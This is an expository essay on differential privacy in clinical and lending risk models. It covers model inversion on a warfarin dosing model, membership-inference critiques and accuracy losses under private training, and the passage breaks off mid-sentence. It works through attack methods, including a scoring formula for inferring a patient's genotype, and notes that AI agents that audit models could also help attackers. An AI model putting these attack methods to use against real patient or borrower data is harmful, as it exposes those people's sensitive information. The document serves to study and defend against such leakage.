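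Medical records are also a major target for criminals, as Knolle and colleagues point out. Advocates of DP are concerned with a different risk, that a model can leak data the institution has otherwise kept safe. A hospital can lock its database and still publish a model trained on it, sell the model to a software company or let outside clinics query it. The hospital then can't control what the model reveals about its patients.

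## The case that lost accuracy does more harm than leakage

Other researchers focus on the people a model makes predictions about. The noise that differential privacy (DP) adds during training makes those predictions worse even if nobody attacks the model. A leak requires an attacker with a motive and some knowledge of the target, and it mostly harms people in the training data. On this view, an institution that trains with DP accepts worse predictions for many people to prevent a leak that may never happen and would harm few.

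Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 would default, and refuses the 10,000 with the highest risk scores. If an ordinary model puts 2,500 of the defaulters in that group, the lender turns away 7,500 people who would have repaid. If a private model puts only 2,000 there, the lender turns away 8,000. The private model then leads to 500 more wrongful refusals and 500 more bad loans in every round of applications.

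The best-known evidence for this view is *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), the first end-to-end test of DP in a medical application. The researchers attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They then trained private versions of the model and simulated what would happen to patients who followed each version's advice.

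### Guessing a gene from a dose

Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests. An international consortium collected records from 21 sites in nine countries and published a linear regression that predicts the right dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. Fredrikson and colleagues trained this kind of model on 2,644 of the patients and kept another 853 for testing. The records are public, but they resemble many datasets that hospitals keep private.

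Their attack, model inversion, runs the model backwards. The attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some background facts, and wants to know which of three forms of VKORC1 the patient has: G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker can also query the model, and knows how common each attribute is and how large the model's errors usually are. Studies often publish both. For each possible genotype $g$, the attacker computes

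$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{x\,:\,\text{gene}(x) = g} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

The sum covers every complete record $x$ that matches the known facts and has genotype $g$. The model's recommended dose for that record is $f(x)$, and π is the probability that a patient with that recommendation takes the known dose $y$. The last factor is the product of the frequencies of the record's attributes. The attacker picks the genotype with the highest score.

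For example, Tom takes 3 mg a day. For a man of his age and build, a hypothetical model recommends 6 mg with G/G, 4.5 mg with A/G and 3 mg with A/A, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 mg. If the three genotypes are equally common, the scores are 8% for G/G, 35% for A/G and 57% for A/A.

On the real patients, an attacker who always guessed the most common form of VKORC1 would be right 36% of the time. With the model, the attacker was right up to 58% of the time, only about 5 points below a regression built specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing. Always guessing the most common form of that gene is right 75% of the time, and even the purpose-built regression could not beat that.

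Fredrikson and colleagues then tried two private methods, training 100 models with each at five values of ε from 0.25 to 100. One, the functional mechanism, adds noise to the coefficients of the regression's error function and then finds the weights that minimise the noisy function. The other adds noise to a histogram of the patient records, generates artificial records from it and fits an ordinary regression to those.

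With the functional mechanism at ε = 1, the attacker did only about 5 points better than guessing, and no better on training patients than on others. At ε = 20, almost no protection remained. The histograms leaked more than the regressions at the same ε, and with them the attacker did better on training patients than on others at every setting.

### The simulated trial

A dosing error matters only if it harms the patient, and blood tests might catch it in time. To find out, Fredrikson and colleagues copied the design of CoumaGen, then the largest completed clinical trial of genetic warfarin dosing, and ran it on a computer. They drew patients from the 853 they had set aside and gave each one 90 days of treatment under three regimes:

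| Days | Standard | Genomic | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 mg a day | Twice the dose the ordinary model predicts | Twice the dose the private model predicts |
| 3–7 | Standard adjustment rules | Same rules, scaled by the predicted dose | Same rules, scaled by the private prediction |
| 8–90 | Adjustment by blood test | Adjustment by blood test | Adjustment by blood test |

The program used pharmacological equations, with random variation between patients, to compute how much warfarin was in the blood and how strongly it slowed clotting. Doctors measure clotting by INR, which is about 1 without treatment and should be between 2 and 3 for most warfarin patients. For each simulated day, the program converted the patient's INR into a risk of stroke, bleeding and death, using rates from an earlier analysis of real patients. It then added up the risks over the 90 days and divided the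 sum by the total under standard dosing.

Standard dosing uses no prediction model, so it cannot leak anybody's records. If a private model's risk relative to standard dosing is above 1, patients would be better off without it. At ε of 5 or less, the risk of death or another bad outcome rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard dosing. Private models began to help only at ε of 20 or more, and even then the private regression did not significantly reduce bleeding. No setting both stopped the attack and helped patients. In their conference slides, Fredrikson and colleagues wrote that this "really matters when inaccuracy is expensive."

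All three regimes followed the same rules from day 8, so the extra risk came from bad doses in the first week and their after-effects. The simulation did not allow for a doctor questioning a strange dose, as a real one might have. The 1.26 is also a relative figure, so if 1 in 1,000 patients would have died under standard dosing, it would mean about one extra death for every 4,000 patients. Randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improved warfarin dosing, as Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledged, so the benefit lost to the noise was itself unproven in real patients.

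### Does model inversion violate privacy?

Many DP researchers think the attack measures the wrong thing. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, responded to inference attacks on machine learning in a 2016 blog post. The argument, as with smoking and cancer, is that a general fact about people is not a secret about any one of them. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a university reading list, includes the post alongside the warfarin study.

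The clearest statement of this argument concerns the US census. Critics of the Census Bureau predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. Their predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, which they took as a sign that the protection was incomplete. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, signed by ten specialists, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that each prediction depends on a pattern in the population and changes if the person moves across the country, so differential privacy was supposed to preserve that pattern.

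The same reasoning applies to warfarin. People with the A/A genotype need less of the drug for biological reasons. An attacker who knew this from a study of other patients could guess from Tom's low dose that he has the genotype, even if Tom had never been in a study.

The warfarin results mostly support this reply. The attack was only about 3 percentage points less accurate on patients outside the training data. (The paper's introduction gives this gap as 4% accuracy, but its detailed results give 3% for accuracy and 4% for AUC.) So roughly 19 of the attacker's 22 extra points came from pharmacology, and DP would not be expected to remove them.

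The remaining gap is a privacy leak, because it exists only for people who took part. It was small but persisted across 100 other splits of the patients. Among 2,644 patients, a gap of 3 points means the attacker correctly guesses the gene of about 80 people because their records were in the training data. DP is designed to prevent this, and the functional mechanism did so at ε of 1 or less. A few patients may have been much more exposed than the average suggests, as Knolle and colleagues found for membership inference, but the warfarin study did not report results for each patient.

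*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) later made the distinction explicit. It uses the warfarin attack to illustrate attribute inference, which means using a model to guess someone's missing details. It measures success only by how much better the attacker does on training records than on other records. By that measure, the warfarin attack scored about 3 points, not 22.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared such attacks with an attacker who has no model and simply fills in the missing fact from similar records. In one test, the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000 in a Texas hospital dataset. The table gives the share of picks that were right:

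| Similar records the attacker has | No model | Can query the model | Can inspect the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Jayaraman and Evans found that an attacker who already had plenty of data gained almost nothing from the model, but one who had only 50 records doubled their success by looking inside it. Training with DP at ε = 1 made no clear difference, and the attack worked about as well on people outside the training data. When they removed the 39 or so most exposed Hispanic patients and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, because the model had learned a population pattern that those patients fitted whether or not they were in the data.

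Jayaraman and Evans nevertheless regard this as a privacy risk, citing the computer scientist Graham Cormode's view that a model creates one whenever it makes guesses about an individual more accurate. The disagreement is about what privacy means. DP protects people from being exposed by taking part in a study, and if that is what privacy means, the warfarin attack is mostly irrelevant. But neither DP nor any other method that leaves the dosing model accurate can provide privacy in the sense of preventing others from working out your genes. An insurer's correct guess affects the patient in the same way under either definition.

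### A better method one year later

The harm in the simulated trial depended heavily on the privacy method. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment on the same warfarin data with output perturbation, which adds noise only to the finished weights. They capped the size of the weights and penalised large ones. This limits how far any one patient can move the result, so the method needs much less noise.

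At ε = 0.2, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Functional mechanism | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the dose | 22.57 | 1.82 |
| VKORC1 guessed correctly | 35% | 45% |

Output perturbation came close to the accuracy of the non-private model at ε = 0.1, while the functional mechanism needed an ε of at least 5 to do comparably well. In the simulated trial, patients also had a much lower risk of death, bleeding and stroke under output perturbation than under the functional mechanism. The figures in the table come from an idealised version of output perturbation, tuned on the private data without counting that tuning against the privacy budget, but a version tuned without the private data did almost as well.

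The attack also improved. The 35% in the first column is no better than guessing because the model had become nearly useless for predicting doses. The 2014 finding that DP prevents model inversion at small ε was therefore largely a side effect of bad predictions. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that if the best possible model can be inverted, so can any private model that gets close enough to it, and that more training data also makes private models easier to invert. At ε = 0.5, using 90% of the available training data instead of 10% cut the squared error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attacker's success from 36% to 40%.

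So the original study was right that a hospital cannot have accurate doses and also hide the link between dose and gene. But DP does not try to hide that link, so we can't infer much from the study about how much accuracy DP loses. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) examines a narrower risk using the same consortium's data. It considers three models, one for each form of VKORC1 the target might have, and tests whether an attacker could tell from the noisy weights which one the hospital had trained. Moderate noise gave meaningful protection and kept dose errors satisfactory, so for a small linear model with a few thousand patients, limiting what a patient's own record reveals did not require dangerous doses.

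### Predicting death in intensive care

The stronger evidence for this view came six years after the warfarin study, from harder prediction problems. Suriyakumar and colleagues used the first 24 hours of each of their 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die there, stay more than three days, or need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with DP-SGD, and also tested a neural network that looks for 14 conditions on chest X-rays. The table gives AUCs, with ε in brackets for the strict setting:

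| Task | Model | No privacy | ε above 100,000 | Strict privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Death | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 (2.65) |
| Stay over three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Stay over three days | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 (2.65) |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 (0.94) |
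| Vasopressors | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 (0.66) |
| Chest X-rays, average | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 (0.84) |

The logistic regression's AUPRC for predicting deaths fell from 0.35 to 0.12 under strict privacy. About 8% of the patients died, so random guessing would score about 0.08. Such a model is too inaccurate for doctors to use in deciding which patients need attention.

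Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the pattern to rare outcomes. Logistic regression lost 0.09 when predicting stays of more than three days, which about half the patients had, and 0.22 when predicting deaths. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training patient helps or harms the prediction for a new patient. In the ordinary mortality model, the patients who died were the most helpful group, with an average influence of 2.28. Under strict privacy this fell to 0.04, and survivors had more influence. Black patients' data lost influence in a similar way.

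Some theory suggests that private models should perform more steadily when the data change, which might have been worth some lost accuracy. The researchers could test this because the hospital switched to new record software in 2008. The private mortality model was steadier through the switch, but across all the tasks they found no link between stronger privacy and steadier performance.

They concluded that DP was not ready for off-the-shelf use in health care, and that doctors have little reason to trust a private model that does worse than they do. They also noted that patients often don't mind their doctors or medical researchers seeing their records, and worry more about companies. One of their suggestions was a different standard for releasing data to for-profit companies, so that hospitals and researchers could keep using the full records.

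### What better methods can and cannot fix

The losses in the table's middle column are hard to attribute to privacy. An ε of 350,000 provides no meaningful privacy, yet logistic regression still lost 0.06 on mortality. Objective perturbation at the same ε scored 0.81, almost the same as the non-private model, so most of that loss must come from how the researchers ran DP-SGD. They trained the ordinary regression with a mature solver and many tuned settings, but trained the private one with gradient descent for at most 20 passes over the data.

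The training setup also put DP at a disadvantage. Each batch of 64 patients was split into 16 groups of four, and gradients were clipped per group. Clipping each patient's gradient separately would have made the noise in the average gradient a quarter as large, with the same ε. The X-ray network has about seven million weights, so even in the loose setting the noise vector was around 265$C$ long, where $C$ is the clipping limit, while the sum of the 16 clipped gradients could be at most 16$C$ long. As expected with so much noise, the network learned almost nothing, and the result is a poor guide to how much accuracy must be lost to DP in medical imaging.

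Some of the accuracy loss follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it would remain with any method. If a guarantee of ε covers one patient, a group of $k$ patients gets a guarantee of $k$ε. Suppose ten patients in a dataset had a rare complication, and the hospital trains with ε = 0.1. Training is then at most 2.7 times as likely to produce any given model with all ten in the data as with none of them, so the hospital can't reliably learn much about the complication from those ten people. At ε = 1, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

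The intensive-care data include roughly 1,700 deaths, far too many for this limit to apply at ε = 3.54, so better methods could still improve the mortality result. The case against DP is strongest for a small hospital studying a rare disease under a strict privacy budget, because better methods can't overcome the limit there.

### Comparing the two harms

Lower accuracy is a certain harm only if the institution uses the private model and would otherwise have used a non-private one. A hospital that tested a mortality model and found an AUC of 0.60 would probably not deploy it, so its patients would lose whatever benefit a better model would have brought. The warfarin study measured this properly, by comparing each model with no model. The intensive-care study measured only accuracy, and a lower AUC does not show how many patients would have been treated differently or died.

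The harm from leakage also lasts longer. A hospital can replace a bad model next month, but it can't recall a leaked copy of a model, and a patient can't change a gene that an attacker has guessed. In the warfarin case the leaked information was fairly mild, since VKORC1 mainly affects how someone responds to drugs like warfarin, and the attacker already knew the dose. Revealing a hidden diagnosis or a past default would do more damage. The possible harm from leakage therefore depends on the dataset, as the accuracy loss does, and an institution can't settle which is worse by pointing out that the accuracy loss is certain.

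The harms of lost accuracy and leakage also fall on different people. Errors affect everyone the model scores, including patients and applicants whose records were never in the training data. The earlier patients and borrowers whose records trained the model bear most of the risk of a leak, and they may get nothing from the model in return. Choosing whichever option does less total harm would let a hospital expose some of its past patients whenever enough future ones benefited.

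Even Fredrikson and colleagues did not recommend releasing the unprotected warfarin model. They wrote that strict control over who can use the model may be the best answer where accuracy and privacy are fundamentally at odds.

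## The case for access limits and attack tests instead

Many risk models never leave the institution that trained them. A bank's default model runs on the bank's own servers, and an applicant learns only whether the bank will lend and on what terms. A hospital's mortality model runs inside its records system, where the doctors who use it can already open their patients' files. Outsiders cannot query these models freely, and many are too small to memorise much. The institution can also attack its own model before using it and measure what leaks. On this view, good security and a good test are enough for most such models, and the noise added by differential privacy (DP) is unnecessary.

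The most direct support comes from a research group in Catalonia that published two critiques of membership inference in 2026.

### Do the published attacks count?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examined 13 influential attacks, which their inventors had tried in 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset. They checked whether each test resembled a real threat:

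| Condition | Threshold | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 pairings with enough information |
| The model is good enough to use | Accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of 50 |
| Accusations are reliable | At least 95% correct when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 |
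| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model to train, and a cheap way to reach a verdict | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset.

The reliability condition matters because most people an attacker might test are not in the training data. On a dataset of shopping records, the likelihood-ratio attack correctly flagged 4.1% of members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 98% of the people it flags are members. If a hospital trained a model on 10,000 patients, and 100,000 people could plausibly have been among them, the attack would, at the same rates, correctly flag 410 people and wrongly flag 90, so 82% of those flagged would be members. With a million plausible candidates, it would wrongly flag 990, and only 29% of those flagged would be members.

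Jebreel and colleagues also argue that learning whether someone is in the training data rarely reveals anything new. If the data cover a whole population, the target's membership is already known, and if they cover only part of it, the matching record could belong to somebody else, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. They conclude that the accuracy lost to DP is not justified for most predictive models. They recommend preventing overfitting and, where a dataset is risky, training on a sample of it or replacing the unusual values with synthetic ones.

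The reviewers accept that the deniability argument fails when everyone in a dataset has the same sensitive trait, as in a dataset of HIV patients. Deniability is also weak protection because an insurer whose suspicion rises from 10% to 82% may act without proof. Someone who already knows that the target attended the hospital starts with a suspicion well above 10%.

The condition that an attack use a practical amount of computation is the easiest to dispute. One attack on images of handwritten digits met all the other conditions and failed only because it needed 50 extra models, which take little computation to train when the model is small. For its other critique, the same group trained 256 image models in about 29 hours, and a simple attack on hospital records, described below, took under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

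Few of the 61 pairings involved medical or financial data. In one that did, the attacked credit model scored 92% on its training data and 75% on new data, so a competent lender would not have used it. Results like this don't show whether a well-built credit model is vulnerable.

### The strongest attack on well-trained models

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, reran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). They gave the attacker 256 reference models trained on data from the same source as the target's. Unlike in earlier tests, the attacker could not tune the threshold for an accusation on the target model's own training data or assume that half the candidates were members. They also trained the target models with standard techniques against overfitting, as a careful company would, and started some of them from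 a model pretrained on public images.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The threshold aimed at one false accusation per 100,000 non-members.

| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members caught | Accusations correct if 10% of candidates are members | Accusations correct if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
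| Against overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Here the most accurate model also leaked least, the opposite of the trade-off under DP. The pattern was less clear on the only tabular dataset, which had 197,324 shopping records. Techniques to reduce overfitting cut the share of members identified from 0.52% to 0.02%, but also lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%.

The attack was also inconsistent. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds, it flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. An institution therefore can't run the attack once, remove the people it flags and assume the rest are safe. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable. The researchers also point out that this instability does not make any particular model safe. A patient is affected by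 the model the hospital deployed, whatever a retrained version would have revealed.

They propose dividing the model's average error on new data by its average error on training data, a check that needs no attack. Error here means the quantity that training minimises, so it takes the model's confidence into account. Across 41 versions of their models, those with a ratio below 2 leaked much less. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a ratio of 71, even though its accuracy was only about 6 points lower on new images than on training images. Any lender could compute this ratio in minutes, but because it is an average, it can't identify which borrowers are exposed.

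None of the four datasets is clinical or financial. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues warn that ordinary precautions may fail when data are scarce, when outcomes are rare or when the attacker can see inside the model. In these cases, they recommend combining attack tests with formal guarantees. The first two conditions both apply to a small hospital that predicts rare deaths.

### A test on hospital records

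*Balancing Privacy and Utility in Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports tests of both kinds of protection on 100,000 diagnosis records from one hospital. It compares three levels of de-identification. The weakest kept three characters of each diagnosis code and grouped ages into three-year bands. The next kept two characters and used ten-year bands. The strongest also deleted every record whose combination of details appeared in fewer than five records.

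The rule deletes records with unusual combinations of identifying details, which makes it harder to match a record to a named person. The share of records deleted rises quickly with the number of details, and it was 56–66% when the researchers included the quarter of admission and the type of diagnosis. A model trained on the remaining records learns less about rare cases.

The researchers also trained the model with and without DP-SGD, using ε ≈ 2.5, and attacked both versions:

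| | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a membership inference attack | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| AUC of the model | 0.975 | 0.729 |
| AUC of a copy trained on the model's answers | 0.985 | 0.486 |

A stronger attack with reference models reached only 0.515 without DP. DP therefore gave no measurable protection against membership inference in this test, and it cut the model's advantage over guessing by about half. The researchers still call the private model's performance clinically acceptable, citing its 95% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide if the outcome is rare.

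The main benefit claimed for DP is that it prevents others from copying the model. But the copy's predicted probabilities differed from the private model's by only 0.002 on average, even though the two models' answers were uncorrelated. Both models were probably giving almost every patient the same risk, which would leave very little to copy. DP also doesn't promise to prevent copying, because its guarantee covers the training records, not the model.

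The study supports the view that a well-fitted hospital model may leak little, but its main attack results are averages. Some diagnoses had attack AUCs above 0.6, but most of these groups had only about 20 to 40 records, and none of the results held up under a stricter statistical check. With so few records, the test could easily have missed a real leak. The researchers did not score each patient separately, a method Knolle and colleagues used in their audit to find a few highly exposed patients despite a reassuring average.

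### Limiting what outsiders can see

Under restricted access, only named staff can query the model, and the institution logs their queries. This stops strangers on the internet, the attackers assumed in most attack papers. It does not stop a dishonest employee, a software supplier that holds a copy of the model or a thief who steals one. The protection also ends if a lender later sells its model or sends it to a partner, whereas a DP guarantee still holds after the transfer.

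Limits on the number of queries mainly prevent copying, since membership inference can work with one query per target. Without DP, the copy in the Korean study had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original. Someone with permission to query a model can therefore build a working replica and study it without limit.

Federated learning makes access harder to control, because each hospital usually receives the finished model and one careless hospital can expose information about the patients of all the others.

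Another option is to return decisions without probabilities. In the German Credit test by Wahdany and colleagues, this made the attack much weaker. It does not remove the leak, because some attacks use only the predicted class. Withholding probabilities is also hard to do properly in lending, because a lender that charges riskier borrowers more reveals something close to the model's probability in the interest rate. In a hospital, the doctor usually needs the probability, because a 6% risk of death and a 45% risk call for different care.

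Simpler models also memorise less, as Knolle and colleagues found when they compared logistic regression with random forests. But a simple model doesn't guarantee privacy for an unusual patient in a small dataset.

### Noise in the answers

An institution can also keep the model as it is and add noise to each answer, a method called private prediction. *DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021), an early comparison of five places to add DP noise, used LendingClub loans, COVID-19 records and a set of images. Adding noise to the predictions reduced accuracy the least on all three datasets, but those models also leaked more information.

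Under DP, every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. The standard method splits the records into separate groups, trains a model on each group and returns a noisy majority vote. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) found in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that, with a fixed budget, this method's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the number of queries grew.

Their alternative, PAC privacy (for "probably approximately correct"), adds noise according to how much each answer depends on the choice of training data. The institution draws 128 random subsets of its records, arranged so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. It secretly picks one of these models to answer all queries. For each new applicant, it runs all 128 models and compares their predictions. If they all predict "will repay", the answer reveals nothing about which subset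 is in use, so it needs no noise. If they disagree, the institution adds noise in proportion to the disagreement. After each answer, it calculates what an attacker could have inferred so far and adjusts the noise for the next one.

Before making any queries, an attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a given record is in the secret subset. Zhu and colleagues prove that, at the strictest setting, a million queries can raise this to at most 51.08%. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8% on a census dataset about income, and from 92.0% to 90.3% on a bank's marketing records. The second loss is larger than it looks because about 89% of the bank's clients turned the offer down. Always predicting "no" would score about 89%, so the noise removed roughly half of the model's lead over that rule.

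The loss also falls mainly on borderline cases. If 127 models agree and one gives a different answer, the formula at the strictest setting requires noise with a standard deviation in the thousands, while the possible answers differ by only about 1, so the reply is close to a coin flip. Clear-cut applicants would get the right answer, but borderline ones would get a random decision, which a lender would struggle to defend. Looser settings give better answers but much weaker protection. At one of them, the bound on the attacker's success reaches 91% after only 100 queries.

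The method returns only a predicted class, so it cannot supply the probabilities that doctors and lenders often need. The institution must also keep the model secret. The guarantee is weaker than DP's because it averages over the random choice of subset from a particular pool of records, while DP covers the worst case for any dataset.

### What a passed test proves

An attack test gives a lower limit on leakage, because a better attack might find more, while a formal guarantee gives an upper limit. Zhu and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10. At one of their middle settings, the formal bound after a million queries was 100%, so it no longer guaranteed any protection, but the attack they ran was right only 65% of the time. The attack made the best possible use of the answers it received, but nobody knows how to choose the most revealing queries. The true risk therefore lies somewhere between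 the two figures, and a hospital that relies on tests knows only the lower one.

The choice of measure also affects which attack looks stronger. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 models, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues compared a very simple attack with a version of the likelihood-ratio attack that needs less computation. The simple attack had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56. But when each attack wrongly flagged one non-member in 1,000, the simple one identified 0.10% of members and the other identified 3.26%. A hospital that chose between them by AUC would have picked the attack that found about a thirtieth as many members at that error rate.

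A small percentage can also mean many people. The best-protected model in the group's CIFAR-10 test revealed the membership of 0.08% of its training examples. At the same rate, a model trained on a million borrowers would expose 800 people.

### Cheap audits and cheap attacks

Most hospitals lack the staff to run these tests, but AI agents may be able to run them instead. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a trained clinical model, patient records and written instructions, but no working code. Each agent had to program four security tests, including a membership inference attack, and report a combined score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. All 54 runs cost about $47.

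An audit that costs about a dollar is useful only if the test is good. In Eniolade's reference results, the membership attack was right at most 52% of the time on any of the six models, which included logistic regressions and random forests. Eniolade warns that this older type of attack can substantially underestimate leakage. An agent could therefore run it correctly and still give a hospital false reassurance.

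The same skills could help an attacker who doesn't know how to program the attack. The agents in this study had the model file, the patient records and a list of who was in the training data. An outsider would have to find a way to query the model and obtain records worth testing, and access limits can still make both difficult.

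## How much accuracy clinical models lose

The case against differential privacy (DP) in medicine rests mainly on two older studies, a 2014 warfarin simulation and a 2020 study of intensive-care models. Newer studies cover more patients and use better methods, and their results range from almost no loss of accuracy to models barely better than guessing. The loss depends mostly on how many patients the model learns from, how rare the outcome is, how large the model is, whether it starts from public data, and where the programmer adds the noise.

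### What 74 studies report

The broadest review, by Mohammadi and colleagues, covers medical studies published up to March 2025. Models usually stayed clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, especially for medical images, and often lost a lot of accuracy at ε of about 1. On chest X-rays, for example, AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 at ε = 7.9 and to 0.84 at ε = 0.5.

Risk models mostly use health records and other tables, and the review has fewer results on these. Four come from Al Aziz, Chin-Cheong, Fan and Tang, each with colleagues:

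| Study | Task | Measure | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Aziz | Classification | AUC | about 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Chin-Cheong | Generating artificial health records | AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fan | Regression | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | about 17 | about 21 | about 18 |
| Tang | Classification | F1 | 0.196 | 0.198 | not given |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with 1 being perfect. Tang's model lost no F1 under DP, but its F1 was already poor without it. The other three models lost a good deal at ε = 1, and their losses at the looser setting ranged from small to large.

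The review supports few conclusions beyond this because the studies used different data and measures, few tried several values of ε, and many didn't report δ or the clipping limit. One study of tissue images reported lower accuracy at ε = 10 (78%) than at ε = 2.9 (81%), although the higher ε requires less noise. Differences of a few percentage points between single training runs may therefore be due to chance.

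### Deaths in hospital and false alarms

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2020 intensive-care study. It uses 466,351 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same hospital database, and about 2% of the patients died in hospital. Five care units of one hospital, including the emergency department and the labour ward, stood in for separate institutions. They trained a shared neural network by federated learning, and in the private version each unit ran DP-SGD on its own records.

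The table compares the two versions. The lower rows convert the reported precision and recall into alarms per 10,000 admissions, of which 198 end in death.

| | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| AUPRC | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| F1 | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Alarms | 397 | 960 |
| Deaths flagged | 88 | 133 |
| False alarms | 309 | 827 |

The private model's AUC was almost as high as the ordinary model's, but a doctor using it would see more than twice as many alarms, with about seven for every death flagged instead of four or five. The private model also flagged 45 more of the patients who died. This is not a benefit of DP, because a hospital could also flag more deaths with the ordinary model by lowering its alarm threshold. Tertulino set each model's threshold to give the best F1 on separate data, which made the private model's alarm more sensitive.

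AUC can hold steady because it averages over every pair of one patient who died and one who survived, and most survivors are easy to rank below the patients who died. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and the hospital raises an alarm for the 200 with the highest scores. If 80 of those 200 die, 40% of the alarms are correct. Now suppose noise moves 100 survivors from the bottom of the ranking to the top, pushing out the lower half of the old alarm list. If that half contained 30 of the 80 deaths, only 25% of alarms are now correct. But AUC falls by only about 0.01, because the 100 patients are about 1% of survivors.

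Tertulino suggests that DP disturbed the predicted probabilities more than the ranking of patients by risk. A change in probabilities alone can't explain the lower AUPRC, which depends only on the ranking. The ranking must have changed near the top, among the patients who trigger alarms.

Chance may account for part of the drop in AUPRC from 0.255 to 0.215, because Tertulino ran the comparison with DP only once. Across five runs without DP, the AUPRC averaged 0.230 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the 0.255 in the table was above average, and the private model's 0.215 is within one standard deviation of the average. The drop in F1 is harder to attribute to chance, since the five runs averaged 0.273 with a standard deviation of 0.015.

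A more serious problem is that the reported guarantee applies to single training rows, many of which were invented. Tertulino gives ε values from 1.19 for the emergency department to 9.12 for the labour ward. Before training, every unit except the labour ward balanced its data with a version of SMOTE, the blending method described earlier. In the emergency department, this turned about 6,000 real deaths into roughly 250,000 rows, so each patient who died shaped around 80 invented rows. DP-SGD limited the influence of each row, not of each patient. The real ε for the patients who died could therefore be many times higher than 1.19. The guarantee also covers only single admissions, and patients in the database had more than two on average.

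Federated training reduced accuracy more than the noise did. A model trained on the pooled records had an average AUC of 0.929 and an AUPRC of 0.312, compared with 0.897 and 0.230 for the federated model without DP. Some of these scores may be unattainable in practice, because the models used the total number of diagnosis codes for each admission, which a hospital normally finalises after the patient has left.

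DP can also protect a whole hospital's contribution by hiding whether it took part. Tertulino puts the ε for this version at between 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is no protection. There were only five participants and all of them took part in every round, so random sampling can't hide any of them. The emergency department supplied 80% of the admissions, so hiding its presence would mean hiding most of what the model had learned.

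### Too few patients

*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) used data from far fewer people. Its model used questionnaire answers from a survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities to predict who would test positive for HIV. Each city acted as a separate institution, with between 59 and 127 men in its training data and 1,427 across all the cities.

The researchers chose four noise levels that, by a common rule of thumb, should have given ε of about 1, 2, 4 and 8. When they calculated ε for each city, the highest values were 22, 47, 93 and 224. Random sampling did little to lower ε in Bucharest, which had only 59 men, because each man had an even chance of being in any given batch. With the setting that gave Bucharest ε = 93, ε would have been 20 at a site with 1,000 people and 5 at one with 10,000.

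Rahman and colleagues then added enough noise to reach the smaller values of ε:

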